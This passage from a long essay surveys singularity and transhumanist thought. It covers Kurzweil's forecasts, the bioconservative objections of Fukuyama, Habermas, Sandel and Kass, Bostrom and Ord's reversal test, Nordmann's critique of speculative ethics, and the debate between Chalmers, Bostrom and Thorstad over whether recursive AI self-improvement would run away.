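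Kurzweil then made a much broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. He seems to have counted each decade at the pace it reaches by its end, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and so on, for a total of 20,460. Continuous doubling gives about 14,800. The larger problem is that "years of progress" cannot be measured the way instructions per second can, so the chart of 49 machines cannot confirm the broader claim.

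In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He placed the singularity in 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

### The merger of humans and machines

Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil thought people could say a good deal about life after the singularity. He described it as a period of change so rapid that it would seem like a break in history, although growth rates would remain finite. He expected people to keep up by adding machinery to their brains. In an article for a general audience, he included the "merger of man and machine" in his explanation of the word "singularity".

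This merger connects the three concepts, because people become superintelligent, the singularity is the period in which they do, and transhumanism gives the reason to welcome it. The merger also seems to remove Good's problem of keeping the machine docile, since people would not need to control a machine that is part of them.

That last step is doubtful. Kurzweil predicted that by 2100 the non-biological part of civilisation's intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. If so, the biological part would contribute almost nothing to the thinking, and whether the whole still counted as human would depend mostly on how people defined the word. Vinge had seen the same difficulty for a single person who lived forever. The person's mind would have to grow to avoid repeating itself, and if it grew enough, it might look back and feel little in common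 with the person it had been.

### Objections and replies

Kurzweil supported the broader claim with a series of milestones, from the first cells through the evolution of humans to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them. Critics objected that he had chosen events that fit. In his 2005 book he responded with fifteen lists of milestones from other people's work, which showed much the same pattern. This answered the charge that he had picked the events himself, but all the lists could still share a bias, because people remember recent events in finer detail. Suppose a list has milestones 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before the present. A scholar in 1500 who remembered the past in the same proportions would have produced a list with the same shrinking gaps, pointing to a climax in 1500.

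Another objection is that growth in a finite world follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Kurzweil agreed that this happens to each technology, but he replied with the third step of his law, that a new method takes over as the old one runs out. Computing had already passed from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. That history is accurate, but five methods in one field do not guarantee a sixth. Airliners became much faster when jets replaced propellers, but they still cruise at about the speed they reached in the 1960s.

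Sceptics also said that Kurzweil had generalised from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A head of science at IBM had suggested that this was only "a set of industry expectations and goals" which chipmakers worked to meet. Kurzweil replied that the growth in computing power began decades before anyone made a chip, so chipmakers' plans could not be its ultimate cause. This is a good answer for computing. To extend the law to technology in general, he needed similar curves for other technologies, and he did collect some. But a steep fall in the cost of reading genes, for example, need not lead to an equally steep rise in the number of diseases that doctors can cure.

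### How the forecasts turned out

In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil forecast that computers would "disappear" by 2009. He expected glasses and contact lenses to write images directly onto the retina and provide fully immersive virtual reality, and everyone to have very fast wireless Internet access at all times. In 2009 people still used laptops and early smartphones. Google began selling display glasses to a small group of testers only in 2013, and they were far from immersive. He was closest on wireless access, which was spreading quickly in 2009 but was neither universal nor especially fast.

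Kurzweil's claim about computing is easier to test. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and other methods to keep computing power per dollar growing at an ever faster rate. Computing power per dollar did grow enormously, but not at an increasing rate. In 2001 he reported that it doubled every year, and by his law the doubling time should have become shorter since. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which implies a doubling time of about twenty months. Over 25 years, annual doubling multiplies computing power per dollar by more than 33 million, while growth by a factor of 1.5 a year multiplies it by about 25,000.

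In *Reinventing humanity* Kurzweil also predicted that the years from 2000 to 2014 would bring as much progress as the entire twentieth century. Nobody can settle this without a unit of progress, but life expectancy, one measure that transhumanists care about, counts against it. American life expectancy rose by almost thirty years during the twentieth century and by about two between 2000 and 2014.

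Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up much better. With three years to go, models are already far better than humans at many tasks, and the forecast no longer looks like a wild guess. If it comes true, however, that would not make all of his reasoning right. He expected engineers to get there by reverse-engineering the brain, but the companies that built today's models mostly did not do that.

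### Three ideas and one reputation

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology*, joined the singularity and transhumanism in its title. The link gave transhumanists a reason for urgency and the singularity a hopeful ending. But it also let critics who found a weakness in one idea dismiss superintelligence, transhumanism and the singularity together.

Hughes, although a transhumanist himself, called the singularity a "techno-Rapture", after the belief of some Christians that God will suddenly take the faithful to heaven. He acknowledged that its supporters, unlike other believers in a coming apocalypse, argued from measurable trends. He thought the idea also appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it would arrive without any collective effort. This may explain why some people found the singularity attractive, but it has no bearing on whether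 machines can improve themselves or whether medicine should try to slow ageing. Similarly, the absence of retinal displays in 2009 does not refute Good's argument, and Moravec's indifference to people's fate is no argument against a memory drug. Critics who drew such conclusions were reasoning badly, though Kurzweil himself had presented the ideas as a package.

Transhumanists had never all accepted this whole set of ideas. Even in the 2002 poll of the Extropian mailing list, where the average respondent expected the next great upheaval in 2017, about a fifth expected none.

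## The dispute over changing human nature, 1998 to 2009

By 2004, Francis Fukuyama, Jürgen Habermas, Michael Sandel and Leon Kass had published objections to the kinds of change defended in the 1998 Transhumanist Declaration. Transhumanists called such critics bioconservatives, meaning people who think society should reject some enhancements even if they are safe. Despite the shared label, their politics differed. Kass chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, and Fukuyama and Sandel were members, but Sandel was a critic of markets and Habermas was a prominent left-wing German philosopher. All four wrote mainly about genes and drugs and said little about intelligent machines.

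### Fukuyama on equal rights

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight policy intellectuals which idea would most threaten humanity if people embraced it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama answered with an essay titled *Transhumanism*. He noted that the American Declaration of Independence called all men equal but did not count women or black people, and that it took long struggles to establish that simply being human entitles someone to equal rights. Fukuyama thought this achievement rested on a belief that all people share a human essence, which matters more than their differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people altered that essence in themselves, they might claim superior rights, and everyone else would have lost their best reason for refusing. He also thought human virtues and faults were linked, so that people who never felt jealousy, for instance, might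 never feel love.

Bostrom (2004), in a reply also called *Transhumanism*, found three assumptions in this argument: that there is a single human essence, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would destroy it. He doubted that such an essence exists, since the human gene pool has always changed. The most defensible candidate was something broad, such as the capacity for moral agency, which people would still have whether or not they were enhanced to remember more or live longer.

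Bostrom rebuts the claim that enhancement removes the basis of equal rights, but Fukuyama's prediction about how enhanced people would behave is harder to dismiss. People with equal legal rights have often treated each other badly, and today's differences in ability are small compared with those transhumanists hoped for. This is a reason to worry about very unequal enhancement, whether or not humans have an essence, but it gives little reason to oppose a memory drug that everyone can get from a pharmacy.

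### Habermas on being the author of one's life

In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, Habermas asked how people would regard a genetic design that their parents had chosen for them, rather than appealing to a fixed human essence. Teenagers can argue with their upbringing, give up the piano and move out, but they cannot reject their genes in the same way. Habermas feared that people designed by their parents could not see themselves as having sole authorship of their own lives. He also feared that they would not be on an equal footing with their parents, because they could never design their parents in return. He accepted genetic treatment of serious disease, since parents can reasonably presume that the child would agree to it.

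In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) explained that Habermas regarded this idea of a free and responsible person as a product of modern history that could change. Habermas thought modern people still had to judge from this idea because they have no other standpoint.

The British philosopher John Harris replied that no child has ever consented to its genes, or to its native language and schooling, which are also hard to undo. *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics* (Rueda, 2023) lists Harris among those who argue from consistency. They hold that anyone who lets parents improve a child's mind through education needs a reason to forbid the same improvement through biology.

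Harris is right that lack of consent can't be the whole objection, because it applies to every birth. Another objection is that someone else's intentions shaped the designed child's body. How much this matters probably depends on what the parents chose. A better memory is useful in almost any plan of life, including plans the parents would hate. A body built for long-distance running would impose more of the parents' intentions on the child.

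### Sandel on gifts

Sandel, an American political philosopher, cared more about the parents' attitude than about the child's freedom. In "The Case against Perfection", a 2004 essay in The Atlantic, he argued that people should appreciate children and talents as gifts, which nobody fully earns or controls. He thought parents who choose their children's traits lose what he called an openness to the unbidden. He also expected political harm, because people who think their success is partly luck have a reason to help the unlucky, and they would feel it less if abilities became a matter of choice.

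Julian Savulescu, a philosopher at Oxford, took nearly the opposite view. He had argued in 2001 that parents who can select among possible children have an obligation to select the one expected to have the best life. For Savulescu, health matters because it helps people to live well, so the reason for curing a disease is also a reason for improving an ability. This argument is a problem for Sandel, who did not want parents to accept a child's leukaemia as a gift. Sandel answered that medicine restores natural functions while enhancement tries to master them. That distinction is clear for leukaemia but much less clear for a poor memory, which can be a symptom of disease or just the low end of the normal range. Savulescu's principle also has a difficulty, because it requires parents to rank possible lives, and they may do so by the prejudices of their neighbours.

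### Kass on repugnance

Kass, a doctor who became a bioethicist, made the most direct appeal to feeling. Writing against human cloning in 1997, he conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance was "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which people could not fully express through reason. One of his examples was consensual incest between a father and daughter. Most people are sure it is wrong, and would stay sure even if somebody refuted every reason they gave.

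Hughes, in *Citizen Cyborg*, dismissed disgust at new technology as a "yuck factor". Haldane had argued in 1923 that such disgust fades, and the first test-tube babies did horrify people who would now be happy for the parents. Kass agreed that repugnance can be mistaken, so the disagreement is about how to tell wise repugnance from foolish. That seems hard to do without looking for reasons, and the judgment would then rest on those reasons rather than on the disgust. Disgust may still be useful as a warning to look more closely.

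The council that Kass chaired relied more on argument. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, it worried that a much longer life, with its end out of sight, might lose some of its worth. It then asked whether, in that case, medicine had already gone too far and people ought to give back some of the years they had gained in the twentieth century. It answered that it did not want shorter lives, and soon dropped the subject. Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Toby Ord discussed this passage in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They thought the council had stopped just before the interesting question, which was why the present maximum lifespan should happen to be the best if a longer one and a shorter one would both be worse.

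### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord turned this question into a general check for status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. They had good evidence that the bias exists. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep what they had, and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers were getting. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable one. Customers' tastes are unlikely to have matched their existing supply so closely by chance.

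Now suppose that a safe, cheap treatment would raise average IQ from 100 to 103 on today's scale. A critic thinks the result would be bad on balance, because people would get bored more easily, compete harder and invent worse weapons. The test runs as follows:

1. Consider the same change in the opposite direction, a fall in the average from 100 to 97.
2. A critic who would welcome the fall is consistent and passes.
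3. A critic who thinks the fall would be bad too must believe that 100 is a local optimum, a value from which a small step either way makes things worse. If W(x) stands for how well a society does with average intelligence x, the critic claims that W(100) is greater than both W(97) and W(103).
4. Very few of the possible values can be local optima, so it would be surprising if the actual average were one of them.
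5. The critic therefore owes an explanation. Without one, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test works well against the common claim that intelligence only helps people get ahead of each other, so nobody would gain if everyone had more. Bostrom and Ord quote a bioethicist who asked what the status of Eton or Oxford would be if all could go there. If that claim were true, a chemical that lowered everyone's IQ by three points would do no harm, but few people would accept this reasoning about lead in the water supply.

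A critic can meet the burden of proof, and Bostrom and Ord considered four attempts. One is that evolution has already found the best level for a trait. They accepted this for the size of the heart relative to the body but not for intelligence. Larger brains needed more food when food was scarce and made birth more dangerous, but plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced both problems. Another is that the disruption of changing would outweigh the benefits, as Americans may reasonably think about going metric. They answered that new school curricula would be a one-off cost, while the benefits of intelligence would last. A third is that morality concerns only people who will exist anyway, so there is no duty to create cleverer ones. They replied that existing people could take the treatment themselves, and would gain from a younger generation that was better at curing diseases.

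The remaining attempt appeals to risk, and it deserves more weight than Bostrom and Ord gave it. They argued that unforeseen effects can be good as well as bad, and imagined a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as people without being able to foresee literature or humour. This is a good reply to someone who counts only unexpected losses. However, the worst losses are permanent, and a slightly cleverer population might invent a weapon that destroyed everything it had gained. Bostrom and Ord replied that such a population would also be better at preventing pandemics and other disasters. That is plausible, but the reversal test can't show which effect is larger.

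They tried to answer all these doubts at once with what they called the double reversal test. In it, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water and would lower the average by, say, three points. People take a permanent gene therapy that adds three, so the average stays at 100. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and the average will rise to 103 unless somebody intervenes. Almost everyone would oppose adding more poison to keep it at 100. Yet the outcome is the same as if people had taken the therapy without the poison, and anyone who accepts it has already allowed for the risks and the cost of new curricula.

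The story is persuasive about a difference of three IQ points. One weakness is that people may recoil from poisoning a reservoir without having compared a society with an average IQ of 100 to one with an average of 103. Bostrom and Ord admitted that the difference between causing something and allowing it to happen might matter to someone who did not judge by consequences alone.

Bostrom and Ord's test also covers much less than transhumanists wanted. It concerns only consequences, so it doesn't answer most of Habermas's objection. They conceded that Sandel may even pass it, because he seems to think parents already control their children too much. Some changes also fail the test, such as making everyone four inches taller, which would mean altering clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious gain. Clarke (2016) argued that critics have another way to meet the burden of proof and that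 the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed.

The test's most important limit is that it works poorly for large changes. A critic can think an average IQ of 200 would be worse than 100 without believing that today's average happens to be the best, because the best value could easily lie somewhere in between, as Bostrom and Ord said in a footnote. In another footnote they suggested repeating the poison story until the average was far above today's, and asked at which point anyone would want to stop. But people know something about what lead does to children's intelligence and nothing about a society with an average of 180, so their answers would become guesses. The test is therefore a good argument against assuming that the present average is best, but very weak evidence about whether becoming posthuman would be good.

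### Nordmann on "if" and "then"

Both sides had mostly argued as if the technology would arrive, and official science policy encouraged that assumption. In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report on how biology, computing and cognitive science might combine with nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. Its contributors thought direct links between brains and machines might be only ten or twenty years away. In a passage Nordmann quotes, they expected visual communication to replace speech when speed mattered.

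Nordmann had been the rapporteur of a European expert group that published a cooler assessment in 2004. In 2007 he criticised the supporters and the opponents of enhancement alike for doing speculative ethics, which is moral debate about technologies that do not exist and may never exist. He thought they shared a bad habit of reasoning. A writer begins by supposing that some technology might be possible and ends by demanding attention to its consequences, and somewhere along the way the "if" disappears. His clearest example concerns ageing:

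- If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder.
- Stopping ageing may be possible.
- Therefore anyone who questions the research now is complicit in murder.

Nordmann accepted that if the treatment existed, the question would arise. But the argument's conclusion is that the question has already arisen, and the fact that a treatment might someday exist shows only that the question might arise.

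Few writers put it so crudely, and Nordmann mostly collected milder cases. One came from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. These devices could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 by 2006, enough for about five letters. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann thought this forecast relied on the authority of Moore's law, which nobody had shown to apply to this field. The forecast was too early but not absurd. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the pace of conversation. However, the implants picked up signals for moving the mouth, which is different from reading thoughts, a distinction Nordmann had insisted on.

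Nordmann also attacked the common argument that enhancement is nothing new. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had called agriculture, plumbing and clothes attempts to transcend human nature. Nordmann answered that these inventions adapt the world to people who remain limited, as glasses do for someone with weak eyes, whereas enhancers want to remove the limits. The distinction helps separate two aims, but it is a poor guide to which technologies are real. He put vaccination in the first group, although it changes the body itself, sometimes for life.

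Nordmann's attack on the reversal test was less successful. He argued that people who want action on climate change have to produce evidence of warming, but Bostrom and Ord demanded a justification from people who merely declined to prepare for an unknowable future. Bostrom and Ord had asked what to think if a safe treatment existed, without claiming that one was likely, and had put a burden of proof on claims about its value. Nordmann made a stronger objection when he said that human beings are not bundles of separate parameters. A treatment that raised intelligence might change something else that people value, and a test of one parameter would miss it.

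### Moral attention as a scarce resource

Nordmann's other main objection was that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people "must not" squander on "incredible futures" while present developments need it. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, applied this argument to nanotechnology, where a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports on ethics and society had appeared in six years. They thought too much of this work concerned devices that might read people's minds. Meanwhile, ethicists had largely overlooked deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease. It was already helping patients, but it could alter their moods and even their personalities. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* contrasted nanoethics with bioethics, whose founders in the 1960s had studied medical techniques that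 already existed.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache had replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever does most to protect or promote what is valuable, and that the date of a problem does not settle this. A trivial present issue can itself be a distraction. People have to think about possible futures, including what would be at stake in them, to find out which ones matter. A rule against speculation would therefore forbid the work needed to apply the rule sensibly. Rueda, who agrees, points out that a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now.

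Roache also observed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis tells people to prepare for an unlikely event if it would be bad enough. This repairs the inference that Nordmann had criticised, because it replaces "possible" with a probability. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would kill a million people is, on average, as bad as 10,000 certain deaths. But *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) points out that it is difficult to treat the effects of emerging technologies as risks in this way, because their probabilities may be sheer unknowns. If another forecaster puts the chance at one in a million, the 10,000 deaths become one. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so it doesn't help in choosing between the forecasters.

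By 2009 the two sides were closer than they sounded. Nordmann and Rip accepted that hypothetical cases are part of ethics, and Nordmann had already said that philosophers could use immortality or mind-reading to explore what people want, so long as nobody mistook the exercise for foresight. Nordmann and Rip also asked for "reality checks" on the promises that scientists and journalists made. As Roache had said, anyone making such a check has to think about the imagined future in some detail. Nordmann and Rip still insisted that time spent on one question leaves less for others. Others wanted a cleaner break with speculation. That year, DEEPEN, a European research project on the ethics of nanotechnology, had the slogan "Move away from speculative debate!", which the philosopher Armin Grunwald quotes.

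### Which parts survive

Nordmann's logical point still holds. "This may be possible" does not justify "we must act now" without evidence about how likely it is, how soon it might come and whether acting early would help. This applies equally to warnings and promises, so it counts against both a bioconservative who wants to ban a technology nobody can build and a transhumanist who wants to fund it.

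Nordmann's claim that speculation about enhanced humans is unintelligible is the weakest part of his argument. He argued that people cannot imagine themselves as something other than they are, and that nobody can say whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi. But a person can understand what it would mean to keep a good memory at ninety, and can have reasons for wanting it, though Nordmann may be right about a whole new species. His argument gets stronger as the imagined change gets larger, while the reversal test gets weaker.

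The claim about scarce attention is partly right. Roache established that someone has to take a first look at distant possibilities, but that look can be brief, just as an emergency room nurse sees every patient to decide who needs a doctor soonest without fully examining each one. Ethicists gave enhancement much more than a first look. Rueda counts hundreds of publications on enhancements that do not exist, and according to *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*, none of the most prominent papers on the topic dealt with an existing technology. Rueda concludes that the subject probably deserves some attention, but less than it has had. However, the total attention available is not fixed, because the number of ethicists has grown, and many who wrote about enhancement also worked on vaccines or infectious disease. Nordmann and Rip gave examples of neglected questions but did not show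 that ethicists would have studied them otherwise. Experiments on whether distant dangers distract people from present ones came much later and concerned AI.

Rueda distinguishes speculative ethics, which starts from a "what if" and is good for testing principles, from anticipatory ethics, in which philosophers work with scientists to influence plausible developments. Anticipatory ethics is more useful to legislators who need a rule for next year. Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics similarly advises that the more speculative a technology is, the more firmly its analysis should stay theoretical. For example, philosophers can use an imaginary pill that improves everyone's thinking to ask whether greater ability brings greater duties, but not to decide whether surgeons should take modafinil, a real drug that keeps people awake and disturbs their later sleep.

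This advice still requires people to judge which futures are credible, and Nordmann's own judgements had mixed success. He doubted that molecular manufacturing would bring global abundance within decades, and there is still no sign of it. He was right to distrust a newspaper that in 2006 called a life expectancy of 110 within thirty years a conservative scenario. He also criticised Bostrom for writing, in the same year, that picturing 2050 without human-level AI meant making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann objected that Bostrom had gone from a lack of certainty to treating both outcomes as equally likely. That objection was fair, since ignorance alone does not make two outcomes equally probable. But Bostrom's practical conclusion, that people should consider the possibility of such machines, looks far better in 2026 than it did then. Someone who followed Nordmann's advice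 and set the whole list aside would have saved a good deal of time on molecular abundance, but would also have ignored human-level AI, the one item on the list that soon mattered.

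## Whether machines improving machines would run away, 2010 to 2026

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion assumes, without defending it, that the difficulty of making further improvements would not grow faster than the machines' intelligence. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument to make clear where it relies on this assumption. For most of the next fifteen years, people could only debate the assumption. By 2026 AI companies were using AI for a good part of their own research, and outsiders had begun to measure how much difference it made.

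### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. He used "AI" for a machine of at least human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
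2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create further ones, such as a nuclear war, a lasting ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers read "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He therefore claimed much less than Vinge or Kurzweil, and someone who expects nothing dramatic before 2100 could accept his whole argument.

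For the first premise, Chalmers argued that blind evolution had produced human intelligence, so engineers should eventually manage it too, if necessary by copying a brain. The second premise holds only if engineers reach AI by what he called an extendible method, meaning one they can keep improving. Having children is not extendible in this sense, because parents produce human-level intelligence but can't produce superhuman intelligence by trying harder. Later developments have supported this part of the argument, since the companies behind today's models have improved them largely by adding computing power and data to methods they already had.

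The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring "proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems". Suppose AI+ is 10 per cent better than its human designers. If the thesis is true, it can design a successor at least 10 per cent better than itself, and after 73 such generations the machines are more than a thousand times better than the original human designers. The word "always" matters because the thesis has to hold at all 73 steps.

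Chalmers supported the thesis only briefly, observing that a small difference in design ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, seems to make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, found two faults in this argument. First, it rests on a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that the thesis would hold after dozens of rounds of improvement. Second, it treats intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer. Both points are correct, and they leave the thesis without support, though they don't show that it is false.

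### Replies from the 2012 symposium

The journal published a symposium on the paper in 2012. Several contributors, among them Jesse Prinz and Chris Nunn, doubted that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea. Chalmers had partly anticipated this objection, because his argument works equally well with any capacity that lets its owner produce systems with more of it. Skill at AI research is one such capacity, and it is easier to measure than intelligence.

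In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) accepted that people or machines would use human-level AI to create superior successors, and asked what "superior" could mean. He noted that humans had gone from stone tools to robots on Mars with little sign of genetic change in their brains, so minds like ours can achieve a great deal without becoming better minds. He therefore did not count a machine as AI+ if engineers could build it just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. The one real advance he could describe was a mind without the human habit of treating the self as separate from the world. Such a mind might be wiser than any person, but there is no obvious reason it would be better at designing its successor. Conversely, a million fast copies of an ordinary engineer might continue Chalmers's series without ever meeting Shanahan's standard.

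Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems in Brussels, argued in "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out" that intelligence develops through constant contact with the outside world. He did not think a closed system could become superhuman by thinking about its own design, and expected superhuman intelligence to emerge, if at all, from a network of people and computers. A defender of Chalmers can reply that nobody would cut the machine off from the world. But a machine that has to run experiments also has to wait for the results, and the effect of that delay became one of the main questions in 2026.

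### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the problem as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. The formula is true by definition, so it yields no predictions without assumptions about how both quantities behave.

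Suppose the machines do the research and their effort rises in proportion to their intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = kI and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Bostrom considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that dI/dt = kI² and growth is hyperbolic. In his worked example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

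Bostrom gave several reasons for expecting low recalcitrance around human level. If the first human-level AI were a copied brain, engineers could quickly simplify it or copy other people's brains. A system that had learnt from a small collection of text could go on to read the Library of Congress. Its owners could buy more hardware. Thorstad accepted that all of this might happen but denied that it would go on for long. He pointed out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight in software might be all that was missing. Thorstad answered that this just restates the hope that an explosion will occur, which seems right, since Bostrom had no evidence that such an insight exists.

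### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Small differences in how long each doubling takes can determine whether growth runs away. Suppose that some measure of AI ability first doubles in 3.6 months. If every later doubling also takes 3.6 months, ability doubles ten times in 36 months, rising by a factor of 1,024. If each doubling instead takes 0.9 times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. If each doubling takes 1.1 times as long as the last, growth continues but keeps slowing down.

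| Each doubling takes | First four doublings | First ten doublings | Doublings completed within 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 times as long as the last | 12.4 months | 23.4 months | no limit |
| as long as the last | 14.4 months | 36 months | 10 |
| 1.1 times as long as the last | 16.7 months | 57.4 months | 7 |

Growth in the fastest case would not literally reach infinity. After fifty doublings, the next would take about thirteen and a half hours, and long before that engineers would be unable to train and test a new system in time. In practice, it matters more that the three cases look much alike at first. After four doublings they are only about two months apart, so someone with noisy data from the first year could easily mistake one for another.

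In recent models of AI research, progress speeds up only if the machines' productivity as researchers grows faster than the difficulty of improving them further. Each doubling in the quality of AI software makes the machines better researchers, but it also uses up some of the easier improvements, so the next doubling takes more work. If the machines become twice as productive and the next doubling takes 1.8 times as much work, it takes 1.8 ÷ 2 = 0.9 times as long, and progress speeds up. If it takes 2.2 times as much work, it takes 1.1 times as long, and progress slows down. If it takes exactly twice as much work, the pace holds steady.

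A common way to write this is dA/dt = cL^λA^(1−β), where A is the quality of the software and L is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do the research, L rises with A. If the two rise in proportion, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases only when λ is greater than β. Modellers usually express this condition for an explosion as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times quality doubles when total research effort doubles. With λ = 1, r is about 1.18 in the example with 1.8 times the work and about 0.88 in the one with 2.2 times.

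The threshold is higher if research also needs computing power for experiments and that supply stays fixed. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that total effort is the square root of their product. Doubling labour then multiplies effort by only about 1.41. To keep the pace from falling, the next doubling in quality must take less than 1.41 times as much work as the last, instead of less than twice as much.

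### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, allowed for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence. He argued against the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than that of humans.

Thorstad's first objection is that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion, because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and few quantities grow like this for long. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the growth of world population and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. That day has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive, and United Nations forecasters expect the total to level off. The curve failed because people began having fewer children, which the equation left out,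 so it is risky to rely on a curve alone. Critics of the intelligence explosion likewise need to say what would slow it down, and Thorstad's other four objections try to do that. The burden of proof is also lighter for Chalmers, who allowed decades for each stage, than for Bostrom, who thought the take-off would probably last a few years at most and possibly only hours.

The next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they won approval for fewer than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because chipmakers increased their research effort eighteenfold. Thorstad added that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

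Ideas do get harder to find, but an explosion needs only that researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Chip power doubled every two years for 43 years, or 21.5 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more work than the last. A fairly small gain in productivity would outpace that. If each doubling had made chip designers even 20 per cent more productive, progress would have sped up. Faster chips may well not have helped designers that much, since they do not build factories or invent new materials.

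Thorstad also used these figures against Bostrom, who had cited Moore's law as a case of ability doubling under constant effort. Bostrom was wrong about the constant effort, but Thorstad went too far in concluding that the recalcitrance of hardware had risen. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit. By 2014, chipmakers were adding transistors to a chip about three million times faster than in 1971, with eighteen times the effort, so recalcitrance measured in transistors had fallen nearly as steeply as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's conclusion depends on his separate claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than transistor counts.

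He next argued that growth would hit bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Some software may already be close to optimal, and nobody can suddenly mine minerals or build power stations thousands of times faster. This objection is strong against a take-off lasting hours but weaker against one lasting years, because research that ran ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year, and engineers would meanwhile be working on whatever was still slow.

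Physical limits are harder to overcome. Chips overheat if they draw too much power, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Any growth in a finite world must stop somewhere, but we can't infer where from this alone. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs, so human intelligence is physically possible at a tiny fraction of the power a data centre uses. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit were just above human intelligence.

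Thorstad's last objection was that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cited a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If exponential growth in inputs brings only linear growth in intelligence, exponential growth in intelligence would need inputs that grow even faster.

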